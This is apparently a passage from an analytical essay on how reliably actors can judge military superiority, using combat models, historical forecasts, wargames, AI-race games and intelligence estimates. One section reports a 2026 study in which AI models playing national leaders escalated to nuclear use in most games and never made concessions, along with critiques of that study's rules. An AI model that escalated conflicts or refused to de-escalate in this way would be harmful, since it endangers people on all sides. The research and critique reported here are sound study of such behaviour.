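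The same asymmetry makes the method better at refuting a claim of decisive advantage than at confirming one. In 1953, for example, the Eisenhower administration set up a small committee to produce yearly evaluations of a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. In January 1956, when the United States had far more nuclear weapons, the committee presented two scenarios. Eisenhower wrote in his diary that the predicted damage included practically total economic collapse, the loss of the federal government, and about 65% of the population needing medical care, most with no chance of getting it. The evaluation was an untested estimate that depended on assumptions about what Soviet forces could do, but one plausible scenario of that kind was enough reason to doubt that the American lead in weapons was decisive.

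Officials have repeatedly questioned whether such work is worth its cost. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had the committee abolished in the mid-1960s, partly because he thought it duplicated other studies. In March 2025 Pete Hegseth, then defence secretary, ordered Marshall's old office closed, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025). His memo reassigned the staff, cancelled the contracts and asked for a plan, due within thirty days, to rebuild the office in line with his priorities. In October 2025 The Washington Post reported that Hegseth had restored the office but downgraded it.

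The office's critics had a case. A month before the closure, Senator Chuck Grassley had asked Hegseth about the net assessments the office had produced since 2007, and said he suspected financial waste. In the Dupuy Institute's *The Closing of OSD Net Assessment* (2025), a former contractor recalls yearly assessments of the Soviet Union and its allies that apparently stopped in 1991, before the office moved on to a range of other issues. The office cost about $20 million a year and employed perhaps a dozen people. Its defenders, writing for the Washington think tank CNAS (2025), credit it with anticipating the return of great-power competition and China's military challenge by several decades. If so, it achieved Marshall's aim of spotting a trend early, but it could foresee that China would become a serious military competitor without knowing who would win a war with it.

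### Lanchester's square law

Anyone who wants to predict a winner needs a combat model. Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer, published the best-known one in 1914, while thinking about how aircraft would change war. It is simple enough to work through by hand, and it shows what inputs such models need.

Two forces, A and B, shoot at each other until one has no units left. A and B also denote the number of units each side has at a given moment. Each A unit destroys *a* enemy units per hour, and each B unit destroys *b*, so side A loses *b*B units per hour and side B loses *a*A.

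Now consider two quantities, *a*A² and *b*B². When A shrinks by a small amount, A² shrinks by about 2A times that amount. So in a short time *t*, *a*A² falls by 2*a*A × *b*B*t*, which is 2*ab*AB*t*. By the same reasoning, *b*B² falls by 2*b*B × *a*A*t*, which is also 2*ab*AB*t*. The two quantities always fall by the same amount, so the difference between them never changes:

*a*A² − *b*B² = constant

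Under the square law, each side's fighting strength is its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers. Numbers are squared because a larger force fires more shots and also takes longer to wear down. The side that starts with greater fighting strength wins because the other side's strength reaches zero first.

Suppose that side A has 1,000 units, side B has 800, and all units are equally effective. When B is gone, A² equals 1,000² − 800², which is 360,000, so A has 600 units left and has lost 400 to destroy 800. B wins instead if *b*/*a* is greater than (1,000/800)², which is about 1.56. The outcome changes with the effectiveness ratio as follows.

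| Effectiveness of the smaller side's units, relative to the larger side's | Winner | Units the winner has left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Larger side | 699 |
| 1.0 | Larger side | 600 |
| 1.25 | Larger side | 447 |
| 1.5 | Larger side | 200 |
| 1.6 | Smaller side | 122 |
| 2.0 | Smaller side | 374 |

An analyst can count units from satellite photographs, but their effectiveness depends on factors such as training, morale, tactics and maintenance. Even with perfect counts for both sides, an analyst who knows the effectiveness ratio only to within a factor of two cannot say who will win this battle.

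Suppose the analyst's best guess is that the two sides are equally effective, with a 95% chance that the true ratio lies between a half and two, and that the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The larger side then has about a 10% chance of losing. If the whole claim depends on five independent statements, 90% confidence in it requires the chance of error in each to be about 2%. To cut its risk of losing to that level, the larger side would need about 1,150 units. It would need about 1,650 if the analyst could say with 95% confidence only that the ratio lies between a quarter and four.

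The arithmetic also helps the case that an actor could recognise its advantage. If one side has ten times as many units, the other can win only by being more than a hundred times as effective. An analyst may be able to rule that out without measuring effectiveness. So in this model, ignorance about effectiveness matters most when the two sides are fairly close, and a large enough lead in numbers makes up for it.

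All of this depends on the square law, which assumes that every unit can fire at any enemy unit and switches at once to a new target. Lanchester derived a different law for forces that fire blindly into the area where the enemy is. Each side's losses then depend on its own numbers as well as the enemy's, because blind fire hits more units in a crowded area. The constant quantity becomes *a*A − *b*B, without the squares, so 1,000 units beat 800 equally effective ones but keep only 200, and the smaller side wins if its units are more than 1.25 times as effective. Real battles fit neither law well, because armies retreat, hide, bring up reserves and give up long before the last unit is gone.

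Neither version counts the harm the losing side does beyond destroying the victor's units. In Lanchester's arithmetic, the victor in the equal fight loses 400 units and suffers no other harm. If the loser launches a nuclear weapon, a model that correctly predicts the winner still omits the most important part of the result.

### What goes into the models

In 1991 the Office of Net Assessment paid for an attempt to measure combat effectiveness. In *Forecasting Relative Combat Effectiveness*, Hartley, Posen and colleagues (1991) began by conceding that there was no reliable way to measure the quality of troops. They used a model by Trevor Dupuy, a retired colonel and military historian, to estimate from battles in the two world wars how well German, American, British and Russian soldiers had fought relative to one another. They then checked whether good performance went along with each country's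 industrial output, farming (including the number of pigs), schooling, health or finance.

Measures of industrialisation fitted best, and the team used them to estimate that American troops were about 1.75 times as effective as Soviet troops. With that ratio, Lanchester's equations predict that 800 American units would beat 1,000 Soviet ones with about 260 left, although the ratio came from a different kind of model and is not strictly comparable with the one in those equations. The estimate is too uncertain to support that prediction. The battles came from only six pairings, each of Germany against one opponent in one war, and with so few pairings and so many candidate measures, some would fit by chance. Hartley and colleagues presented the work as a feasibility study and did not vouch for its validity. They did show that a plausible value of this unmeasured ratio is close to the point at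 which the predicted winner changes.

*Models, Data, and War* (Stockfisch, 1975) examined the models that the Pentagon used for conventional war. Many of them compared armies by giving each weapon a "firepower score" and adding up the scores. This requires deciding how many rifles equal a howitzer, or how many howitzers equal an aircraft, and Stockfisch concluded that nobody knew enough about war to set these weights. The data on what shells and bullets do also contained major uncertainties, and hard data from realistic field trials were "virtually nonexistent".

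Stockfisch also noticed that one organisation would take another's untested model results as fact and feed them into its own model. Several models can then agree because they share one mistaken input, and officials may take the agreement for confirmation. He recommended asking whether each number came from a measurement or a model and, if from a model, whether anyone had tested it. He wanted the Pentagon to move much of its talent from building models to running field trials.

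Sixteen years later, two other RAND analysts, Paul Davis and Donald Blumenthal, still described military modelling as resting on a "base of sand". Outsiders now have less information about how weapons perform. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reports that the Pentagon has stopped publishing its weapons-testing reports and is cutting its independent testing office. The Pentagon says the cuts will save money, and critics expect costly mistakes.

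### The 1991 forecasts

The Gulf War was a rare public test of combat models. Before the fighting, official and private forecasters published estimates of American losses, each based on an identifiable method. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016) collects most of these estimates. The institute carries on Dupuy's work and so has an interest in how his forecast compares, but it concedes that his casualty estimates were too high. The Barry Posen listed here is a political scientist, not the member of Hartley's team.

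| Forecaster | Method | Predicted American casualties |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, as reported in September 1990 | Computer models, according to press reports | 20,000–30,000 dead and wounded |
| Barry Posen, November 1990 | Casualty rates from Normandy in 1944 and Israel's wars of 1967 and 1973 | 4,000–10,000, with 1,000 dead at the low end |
| Joshua Epstein, December 1990 | His own combat model | 3,000–16,000, with 1,049–4,136 dead |
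| Military medical staff, December 1990 | Planning estimate | 20,000, with 7,000 dead |
| Trevor Dupuy, by January 1991 | Combat model based on past battles | About 5,800 in his preferred scenario, with 1,154 dead |
| John Mearsheimer, January 1991 | Qualitative comparison of the two armies | Fewer than 1,000 dead |

The United States had 148 people killed in action and 467 wounded, or 615 casualties in all, according to the Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the TNDA 1990-91 Gulf War Forecast* (2016). Another 235 died from other causes. The reported Pentagon figures were about 33 to 49 times too high, and Dupuy's preferred figure was about nine times too high. Epstein's range began at about five times the true number and Posen's at more than six. Only Mearsheimer's forecast proved correct. The ground war took four days, after 38 days of bombing, while Posen and Epstein had expected it to last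 two or three weeks.

The forecasts did better on the question of who would win. Brookings' *Estimating Casualties in a War to Overthrow Saddam* points out that nearly all the scholars correctly predicted a short, decisive war with far fewer American casualties than in Korea or Vietnam. Their models showed that the coalition was much stronger, but not how much stronger. A claim of decisive advantage depends on both, since the holder has to avoid unacceptable losses. The 1991 forecasts overestimated American casualties. With an error of the same size in the other direction, a forecast of 600 casualties would have been followed by at least several thousand.

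Some of the official numbers are partly defensible. Marshall had noted in 1966 that military planning estimates include safety margins, and the people who order hospital beds and replacement soldiers have good reason to aim high. The early Pentagon figures also probably described a different operation, a frontal attack on Kuwait by a single army corps and a force of marines. Partly because that plan seemed likely to cause so many casualties, President Bush approved a wide flanking attack with two corps, so the war's actual casualties are not a fair test of the early figures. But in mid-February 1991, long after the plan had changed, Army personnel planners were still predicting 20,000 casualties in the first five days of combat. Anderson's *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm* traces similar overestimates by the staff of Third Army to the doctrine of the time,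 which the Army had developed for fighting the Soviet Union in Europe. The scholars, too, mostly used models and data built for a war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, and this shared source probably explains much of the agreement among the forecasts.

Part of the error came from wrong troop counts, which better intelligence could have corrected in December. Dupuy used public reports of 480,000 Iraqi and 435,000 coalition troops. A later US Air Force survey found that only about 336,000 Iraqis were in or near Kuwait when the bombing began, because units were short of men and many soldiers were on leave. The coalition had about 540,000.

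The bombing then led between a quarter and 30% of the Iraqi force to desert and caused casualties among about a tenth, leaving some 200,000 to 220,000 demoralised troops to face the ground attack. Lanchester's law illustrates the combined effect of the two corrections, although Dupuy's model worked differently. If the troops on both sides were equally good, the published numbers would give the coalition about 0.8 times Iraq's fighting strength, while 540,000 coalition troops against 210,000 Iraqis would give it about 6.6 times. The change in headcount alone reverses the expected winner, and the coalition's troops were also much better.

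Nobody could have counted the deserters in advance. Lieutenant General Thomas Kelly, operations chief for the Joint Chiefs, admitted after the war that "we didn't know how effective the air war would be", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doomsday for War Forecasts* (1991). Epstein told the same newspaper that the Iraqis had not resisted, and that a model of war does not apply when no war takes place. This is a fair account of what his equations covered, but it leaves out of the model whether the enemy will stand and fight, which is the first thing a government would want to know. The political scientist John Mueller, in *The Perfect Enemy*, observes that well-known military commentators paid hardly any attention to Iraqi morale when they explained the victory.

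Dupuy reran his model in March 1991 with corrected assumptions and got 70 killed and 417 wounded for the ground war, much closer to the actual casualties. He did not publish the details, so nobody can check how much he adjusted. Even at face value, the rerun shows only that the model could reproduce the result once the inputs were known, and several of them came from the war itself.

Mearsheimer's success is harder to interpret. On the eve of the bombing he wrote that American forces would "clobber" the Iraqis and reach Kuwait City within a day or two of starting the ground war. "I called this one," he told the Seattle Times (*Prophets And Losses*, 1991). He had judged the difference in quality between the two armies better than the modellers. But he had not foreseen the long air campaign, and he expected quick armoured breakthroughs in the heart of the Iraqi defences to keep losses low.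 With half a dozen forecasts, one was likely to come closest even if none of the methods was sound. Before the war, an official with all six forecasts had no test that would have identified Mearsheimer's as the most accurate.

### The expected fall of Kyiv

In early 2022 most Western specialists expected Russia to defeat Ukraine's regular forces quickly. Fox News reported that General Mark Milley, the most senior American military officer, had told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours of a full invasion. Russian troops reached the outskirts of the city but withdrew after about five weeks without taking it.

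*The Russia-Ukraine War: A Study in Analytic Failure* (2024), a report by Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien for the think tank CSIS, reviews what specialists published before the invasion. It finds that those writing about the Russian armed forces put great weight on new equipment, reforms and official doctrine, and much less on whether the forces could carry that doctrine out. Few of them knew much about Ukraine's armed forces, which had changed a great deal since they began fighting in the country's east in 2014. The specialists were also a small group who often relied on one another's work, so an opinion could look better supported than it was.

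Cohen worked for Marshall in the 1980s, and the elements that Skypek describes come from Cohen's guide to net assessment. By that standard, the forecasters of 2022 assessed a threat but not a balance, because they studied Russia's trends and doctrine at length and gave much less attention to Ukraine's. Studying Ukraine as closely might not have produced the right answer, because much of its resistance depended on what people did in the first days, but it would have given analysts a reason to be less confident.

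In a reply similar to Epstein's, a defender of the forecasts could argue that Russia did not fight the war its doctrine described. It sent columns towards Kyiv on several routes at once, expecting little resistance, and some of its soldiers did not know until the last moment that they were going to war. Analysts who had modelled a competent Russian campaign were predicting one that never took place. This argument is partly convincing, but Marshall had asked in 1966 for methods that allow for bad planning, since bad planning is normal. Cohen and O'Brien's account is also limited, because they examined a known failure and so cannot tell us how often the same habits of analysis have led to correct forecasts.

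Forecasters underrated the invader's superiority in 1991 and overrated it in 2022. An analyst cannot correct for both mistakes with a fixed discount, because a rule drawn from 1991, such as expecting modern armies to win faster and with fewer losses than the models predict, would have made the 2022 forecasts worse. In both cases forecasters knew fairly well what weapons each side had but misjudged how well and how willingly people would fight with them.

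Cohen and O'Brien also argue that the 2022 forecasts did harm before anyone could check them. Governments that expected Ukraine to collapse saw less point in sending it heavy weapons, which it could have used from the first day, so confident forecasts of who would win affected the war itself.

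## What wargames can and cannot show

Combat models have to assume how people will fight. A wargame, a simulated conflict in which people or AI models make each side's decisions, gets some of that behaviour from its players. But somebody still has to decide what each move achieves. They have to guess the effect of a weapon that nobody has used in war before play begins, so the game is not evidence that the guess was right.

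### How a game is built and run

The designer begins with a scenario that sets out who is in conflict, what forces they have and what started the crisis. Players form teams, which American games usually call Blue for the home side and Red for the opponent. Each turn, the teams choose their moves, often without knowing what the others are choosing. Rules or judgements then determine what each move achieves, a step called adjudication, and the teams move again from the new situation. When play ends, the players explain their choices in a debrief, and analysts work out what they have learned from the game.

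Methods of adjudicating wargames vary widely. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes games in which the facilitator decides the outcome, games that use tables to weigh each side's resources, and large games in which a separate group, the "white cell", decides. Umpires often roll dice as well, because real attacks sometimes fail. A small game takes an hour or two, while a full-scale one can last more than a week and take a year to plan.

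Each part of a game has to fill in something that nobody knows.

| Part of the game | What it has to fill in | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | The rival's forces and how the war starts | The designer, from intelligence and guesswork |
| Teams | What real leaders would do | The players |
| Adjudication | What weapons do to an enemy who resists | Rules, umpires and dice |
| Analysis | Whether the result holds outside the game | The analysts |

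Most of the new information from a wargame comes from the teams playing it. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, describe wargames as a way to study human judgement under uncertainty and pressure, and think that how and why players decide can matter as much as what they decide. An analyst may learn, for example, which intelligence players tend to ignore. Players also find options that the planners overlooked and expose flaws in plans that looked sound.

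A wargame cannot show whether a new weapon would work if its organisers assume that it does. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) describes an example from Unified Vision, an American exercise held in 2001. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded a Red force with 21 deeply buried ballistic missiles. At a crucial point the white cell, which umpired the exercise, told him that Blue had destroyed all 21, although Blue's commander had never known where they were. The organisers had assumed that the United States would one day have sensors good enough to find them. The command that ran the exercise then reported to Congress that it had corroborated its concepts, but the exercise had not tested whether the United States could find the missiles.

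AI may make such assumptions harder to get right. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, a 2026 AI Frontiers commentary, argues that adversaries used to understand each other's ways of fighting well enough to project outcomes with wargames, but that the first clash between two military AI systems will probably happen in a real conflict.

### The Japanese games before Midway

In May 1942 the Japanese navy gamed its plan to seize Midway, an American island base in the Pacific. According to the Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021), the officer playing the Americans sent bombers from the island against the Japanese aircraft carriers. The umpire rolled dice and awarded nine hits, enough to sink the carriers *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki did not believe the Americans would be so aggressive, and he trusted the carriers to defend themselves.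 He overruled the umpire and cut the hits to three. The next month American aircraft sank four Japanese carriers at Midway, including *Akagi* and *Kaga*.

People usually tell this story as a warning against senior officers who change inconvenient results. A blog post, *Original Japanese Gaming of Midway, Pt 3 Just Applying the Rules* (2011), argues that Ugaki was applying the rules in the normal way. Its author had no copy of the Japanese rules and relied on British ones from 1921, so the post shows only that the ruling could have been routine.

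The battle supports Ugaki on the narrow question of the nine hits. Bombers based on Midway attacked the carriers that morning and hit none of them, and dive bombers from American carriers sank them. An umpire who let the nine hits stand would have correctly predicted the loss of the two carriers but attributed it to the wrong attack. Dice can represent that attacks sometimes succeed, but one roll doesn't predict which attack will.

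The game also raised a more useful question that did not depend on the dice. Its bombers arrived while the Japanese aircraft were away attacking the island, so what would the carriers do if that happened in battle? In a passage from *The Art of Wargaming* that Stumptner quoted on a military discussion forum, Peter Perla argues that the Japanese failed by ignoring such questions, not by altering a few die rolls. A speaker in a Hoover Institution talk suggests that one reason was that the Japanese ran through their own operation and then asked whether anything could go wrong, whereas games at the US Naval War College always had two sides and taught students to outthink an enemy.

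### Millennium Challenge 2002

A year after Unified Vision, the same American command ran Millennium Challenge 2002, which cost $250 million and involved 13,500 service members. The exercise combined computer simulation with live troops and was set in 2007. Van Riper again led Red, a team of 90 playing a country that participants widely took to be Iraq or Iran, against a Blue team of 350. Zenko notes that Red was supposed to use only weapons such a country might have by 2007, while Blue had equipment the Pentagon did not plan to field until well after 2007, including an airborne laser that it later cancelled.

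Blue opened with an ultimatum that ended in a demand for surrender. Van Riper expected an attack and struck first. The Spokesman-Review reports that he sent sensitive messages by courier and signalled to aircraft with lanterns to avoid using the radio. Missiles launched from the shore, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft overwhelmed the fleet's defences while speedboats full of explosives rammed its ships. Zenko puts the losses at 19 ships, including an aircraft carrier, while Just Security puts them at 16. Van Riper said it was over in five or ten minutes.

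By Van Riper's account, an adjudicator ruled that the attack "wouldn't have happened" in a real war, and the organisers refloated all but four of the ships. They later forbade Red to fire on Blue's transport aircraft and told it to place its air defences in the open, where Blue could destroy them. Van Riper stepped down as Red's commander after six days. Officials announced that the exercise had validated all 11 of its major concepts, but the command acknowledged in its 752-page report that "the end state was scripted".

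There was a case for refloating the ships. Real troops were waiting to practise a landing and had a 36-hour window to do it. Naval Gazing (2018), a blog about naval affairs, argues that the exercise existed to test concepts and train people, so it made sense to learn from the surprise, reset and carry on. It adds that exercises put artificial constraints on a fleet, which in a real war could move freely and hide.

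The sinking is also weak evidence of what would happen to a real fleet, because the simulation's rules determined how many missiles the ships could stop. But whether the right number of sunken ships was 19 or five, Blue's commanders had not prepared for an enemy that struck first with cheap weapons. Blue's commander called the sinking a disaster "from which we all learned a great lesson". The National Security Archive (2024) describes a declassified after-action report that triggered internal warnings about the military's vulnerability to low-tech warfare. An official who read only the public announcements in 2002 would have concluded that the new concepts worked.

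### Taiwan under different assumptions

*The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) describes a CSIS wargame of a Chinese landing on Taiwan in 2026. The team tried to keep the umpires' opinions out of the result by using the same written rules to decide the fighting in all 24 runs. They based China's capacity to ship troops on the landings at Normandy, Okinawa and the Falklands, and used theoretical performance data to calculate how many missiles it takes to cover an airport. They ran the version they thought most likely three times, then varied the assumptions.

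In the most likely version, Chinese troops landed but could not build up supplies, and American submarines and aircraft quickly crippled the ships that had brought them. Taiwan remained autonomous in most versions, but the United States typically lost two aircraft carriers and 10 to 20 other large warships.

The team identified four conditions for defeating the invasion. Taiwan's army has to hold the line. American forces have to join the fighting quickly, and Taiwan has to start with all the weapons it needs, because China can cut off the island for weeks or months. The United States has to be able to fight from its bases in Japan. It also has to hit the Chinese fleet hard and early from outside the range of China's defences. The Debrief reports that China won clearly only when Taiwan stood alone. Eighteen of the runs used assumptions that favoured China, and some of those assumptions concerned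 a single American cruise missile, the JASSM-ER.

The proportion of American victories can't be read as a probability of winning, because the team chose which versions to run and a different selection would have produced a different proportion. Three runs of the most likely version are also too few to measure the effect of luck. A side with only a 37% chance of winning each run would still win all three about 5% of the time.

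The series is more useful for finding out what the result depends on. An American official who claims that the United States could stop an invasion is also making claims about what the Japanese government would allow and whether the Taiwanese would fight, and the games did not test either. Cancian and colleagues write that if Taiwan surrenders before American forces arrive, "the rest is futile".

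Later games show how much the choice of contest matters. Cancian and Heginbotham's *Wargaming Nuclear Deterrence and Its Failures in a U.S.–China Conflict over Taiwan* added nuclear weapons and ran the game 15 times. The pressure to use them was greatest when the invasion was close to a defeat that might threaten Communist Party rule, though defeating the invasion had counted as an American success in 2023. CSIS's *Lights Out?* examined a blockade in 26 games and concluded that any blockade creates pressures to escalate that could lead to a large war. Even if the United States defeated the landing in every run, that would not establish that it would prevail over China, which could choose a blockade instead.

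### Games about an AI race

Intelligence Rising, a game run by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, simulates the race to advanced AI. In its first structured version, two teams played governments and two played technology companies. Each turn, a team could take two policy actions and divide its research effort among branches of a technology tree, and could keep either choice secret. The most advanced technology in the tree is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

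The paper draws on 43 games between 2020 and 2024. The players often split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing bloc used military action to stop the other from deploying its AI. Teams used nuclear weapons in a few games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that a state without a prior guarantee of its autonomy may see a rival's deployment as a threat to its existence. Last-minute negotiations usually failed, and the facilitators came to regard an advance agreement on autonomy as critical.

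The games are useful but limited evidence of how people react when they believe a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage. Most of the players came from groups interested in AI risk, and many games took place in Britain. Players were more comfortable in Western roles than Chinese ones, so the Chinese bloc's behaviour often reflects what Westerners expect of China. The three facilitators also helped design the game and wrote the paper, and they had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games.

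Games also repeatedly ended with several teams reaching the top of the technology tree on the same turn, so no team held the most powerful AI alone. This is weaker evidence about real AI, because the rules control the pace of research and the facilitator could introduce a breakthrough as an independent discovery. A dice roll determined whether the finished AI was safe. Intelligence Rising can show what people do when they expect AI to bring dominance, but it cannot test whether they are right.

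### AI models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had the AI models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers over 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action could differ from the announced intention, and both sides moved at once.

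The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Deadlines changed behaviour sharply. GPT-5.2 lost all its games without a deadline and won six of its eight games with one. Payne also found that opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear moves.

Panda and Reddie call it a category error to treat games played entirely by AI models as wargaming, because such games provide data about the models and little about the people who would fight a war. They also find the escalation unsurprising. In their view, the models were trained on books about nuclear strategy, which dwell on threats and resolve, and on public statements in which governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, so the training material contained much less about how to back down.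 Payne says the method needs calibrating against human behaviour, and describes the study as partly an investigation of "machine psychology".

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects to a rule that sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one to represent accidents. This happened 46 times and led to two of the three all-out nuclear wars. The post objects that each model's totals include these accidents, though Payne does state in the text that GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war.

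The scoring is a bigger problem for anyone interested in who would win. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough gain ended the game. Payne takes the results as support for the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn's idea that the side readier to escalate gains leverage, but much of that idea was already built into the scoring rule. The rules also gave threats against cities much less weight until somebody had used a nuclear weapon, which favoured using one. Mutual destruction required both sides to launch all-out attacks on the same turn. A state that launched one while its rival did something milder could win outright, so the game left out the retaliation that decides whether a real nuclear advantage is worth anything.

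*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a small experiment at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that also suggests escalation depends on the game's rules. The AI players avoided war when they set their own aims, even after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons once the designers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson do not claim to know which difference mattered, because they ran each version only a few times and their players could make any move, whereas Payne's chose from a menu.

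### What thousands of games would add

Payne suggests that AI models could play thousands of games across many scenarios, which would be far too expensive with human players. Playing more games would reduce the effect of luck. If one side wins half of 24 games, its true chance of winning under those rules could be about 20 percentage points higher or lower. After 10,000 games, the margin would be about one point.

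Repeating a wargame, like repeating trials of a weapon, does not correct a wrong assumption. Suppose a designer assumes a new sensor has a 99% chance of exposing each of the 21 buried missiles in Unified Vision, independently of the others, and that Blue destroys whatever it finds. Blue will destroy all 21 in about 81% of games, and 10,000 games will estimate that rate to within a percentage point. But if the real chance is 90% per missile, Blue would actually succeed only about 11% of the time. League and Dawson compare biased players to a butcher's thumb on the scale, because weighing the steak a hundred times gives a precise but wrong answer.

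AI players may also repeat history instead of responding to the game. In a set of Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever the state of the game. Running the games with different models and instructions would expose some of these habits. But nobody can check how AI players behave in a simulated nuclear war against a real one.

A designer would learn more by varying the rules than by replaying the game under the same ones. Thousands of games could show how good the sensor must be before Blue can rely on it. In the example, a 90% chance of destroying all 21 missiles requires about a 99.5% chance for each. Blue's engineers would then know what they have to demonstrate, but not whether the sensor can do it. Designers could also use the games to search for ways Red might escape. Like a net assessment, such a search is better at refuting Blue's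 claim than at confirming it, because it covers only the moves that the rules allow, and the organisers of Millennium Challenge thought that Van Riper's attack would never have happened.

Games between AI models could become better evidence about real contests if governments start to rely on AI for advice. League and Dawson argue that a state might be able to predict some of its adversary's decisions if it knew which models the adversary used, and for what. It would first have to find that out, along with how often the adversary's leaders took the models' advice.

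## Intelligence estimates and how often they are right

Intelligence services try to find out what a rival has and whose advice its leaders follow. When analysts cannot confirm something directly, they write an intelligence estimate, a formal judgement of what is probably true. An actor that claims a decisive advantage would depend on such estimates for most of what it believed about its rivals.

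### From evidence to a stated probability

Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA office that drafted America's national estimates, described the kinds of statement an estimate contains in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). His example is an officer reporting on photographs from a reconnaissance flight. The officer says there is a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway, which is close to plain fact because the camera recorded it. He says it is almost certainly a military airfield, which he infers from the parked aircraft and the buildings. He adds that the country will probably extend the runways one day and use the field as a strategic base. Kent called this last matter literally unknowable, since the country may not have decided. The officer uses the same kind of language for the airfield's purpose, which is a hidden fact, as he does for its future, which is not yet settled.

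In Kent's time, his office drafted each national estimate from written contributions by the other agencies. Some twenty specialists argued over the draft, a board of senior officials oversaw the revisions, and a committee of the agencies approved the text. In March 1951 this process produced the judgement that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Kent what odds he had meant. Kent said about 65%, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, and their odds ranged from 20% to 80%.

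Sherman Kent and a colleague drew up a table to fix the meaning of words that express likelihood. "Almost certain" meant about 93%, give or take six points, and "probable" meant about 75%, give or take twelve. Many other colleagues resisted, and Kent called them the "poets" because they thought language could convey only a general sense of likelihood. The table never became a binding rule. At about the same time, a CIA survey that David Wark reported in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and much disagreement about other terms.

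Vague wording can also mislead a government about its own prospects. In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. Their staff put the plan's chance of success at about 30%, but the chiefs wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had a "fair chance". Kennedy took this to mean the odds were good, and the landing failed within three days.

The current American standard is Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American agencies. The office approved a further revision in June 2023, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community website. The 2015 text has seven bands of likelihood, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%), and no term for complete certainty. If analysts judged each of the five statements in a claim of decisive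 advantage "very likely" (80–95%), and the statements were independent, the chance that all five were true would be between 33% and 77%. If they judged each one "almost certain", it would be between 77% and 95%.

The directive separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for that judgement, which depends on the quantity and quality of the sources and on how well the analyst understands the subject. An analyst can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. An analyst who knows nothing about a rival's secret programme might also put the chance that it exists at 50%, but with low confidence, because one good photograph could move the figure to 5% or 95%. To avoid confusion, the directive bars analysts from stating a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

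In a paper that ODNI released under a freedom of information request, the National Intelligence University (2024) found that agencies disagreed about what earns high, moderate or low confidence, and that analysts appeared to choose "moderate" by default. The university also pointed out that likelihood and confidence are not fully separable, since it makes no sense to say that a country will almost certainly invade tomorrow and then report low confidence in that judgement. An actor that needs to be 98% sure of something therefore needs excellent sources as well as a favourable reading of them. Analysts may not use the official probability scale much. A former analyst who wrote and edited thousands of assessments recalls, in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, that only a tiny percentage followed it.

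### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, and in October it launched Sputnik with the same type of rocket. American agencies then had to forecast how many of these missiles the Soviets would deploy. Their national estimates fell steeply as the evidence improved.

| Date of the estimate | Soviet intercontinental missile force |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 missiles at some time between mid-1960 and mid-1962 |
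| February 1960 | 140–200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 launchers already in service |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers already in service |
| Actual number in 1961 | 4 launchers at the one operational base |

The early figures were mostly forecasts of what Soviet industry could build if Moscow gave the missile priority. Analysts had few photographs to check them against, because American U-2 spy planes made only about two dozen flights over the Soviet Union before the Soviets shot one down in May 1960 and the flights stopped. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about mass production to make his country seem stronger than it was. The U.S. Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles of its own, gave higher numbers than the Army and Navy.

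The Soviet leadership had in fact decided to build only a few of these missiles and wait for a better design, because the missiles were enormous, took hours to prepare and needed huge launch sites. In 1957 this plan was not fully settled, so no photograph could have revealed it. By 1961 it was settled but secret, and American satellites exposed it. The first satellite to return film successfully, in August 1960, photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. The photographs were good evidence that the Soviets had few missiles, since analysts could hardly have missed hundreds of launch sites of that size.

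During these years the United States was well ahead in long-range nuclear forces, but many of its leaders did not believe it, and Kennedy was campaigning for the presidency on the claim that the country was falling behind. The corrected estimate was good enough to end the scare, but it was still two to six times too high. Someone planning to destroy every launcher would have needed to know where each one was.

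### Iraq's weapons in 2002

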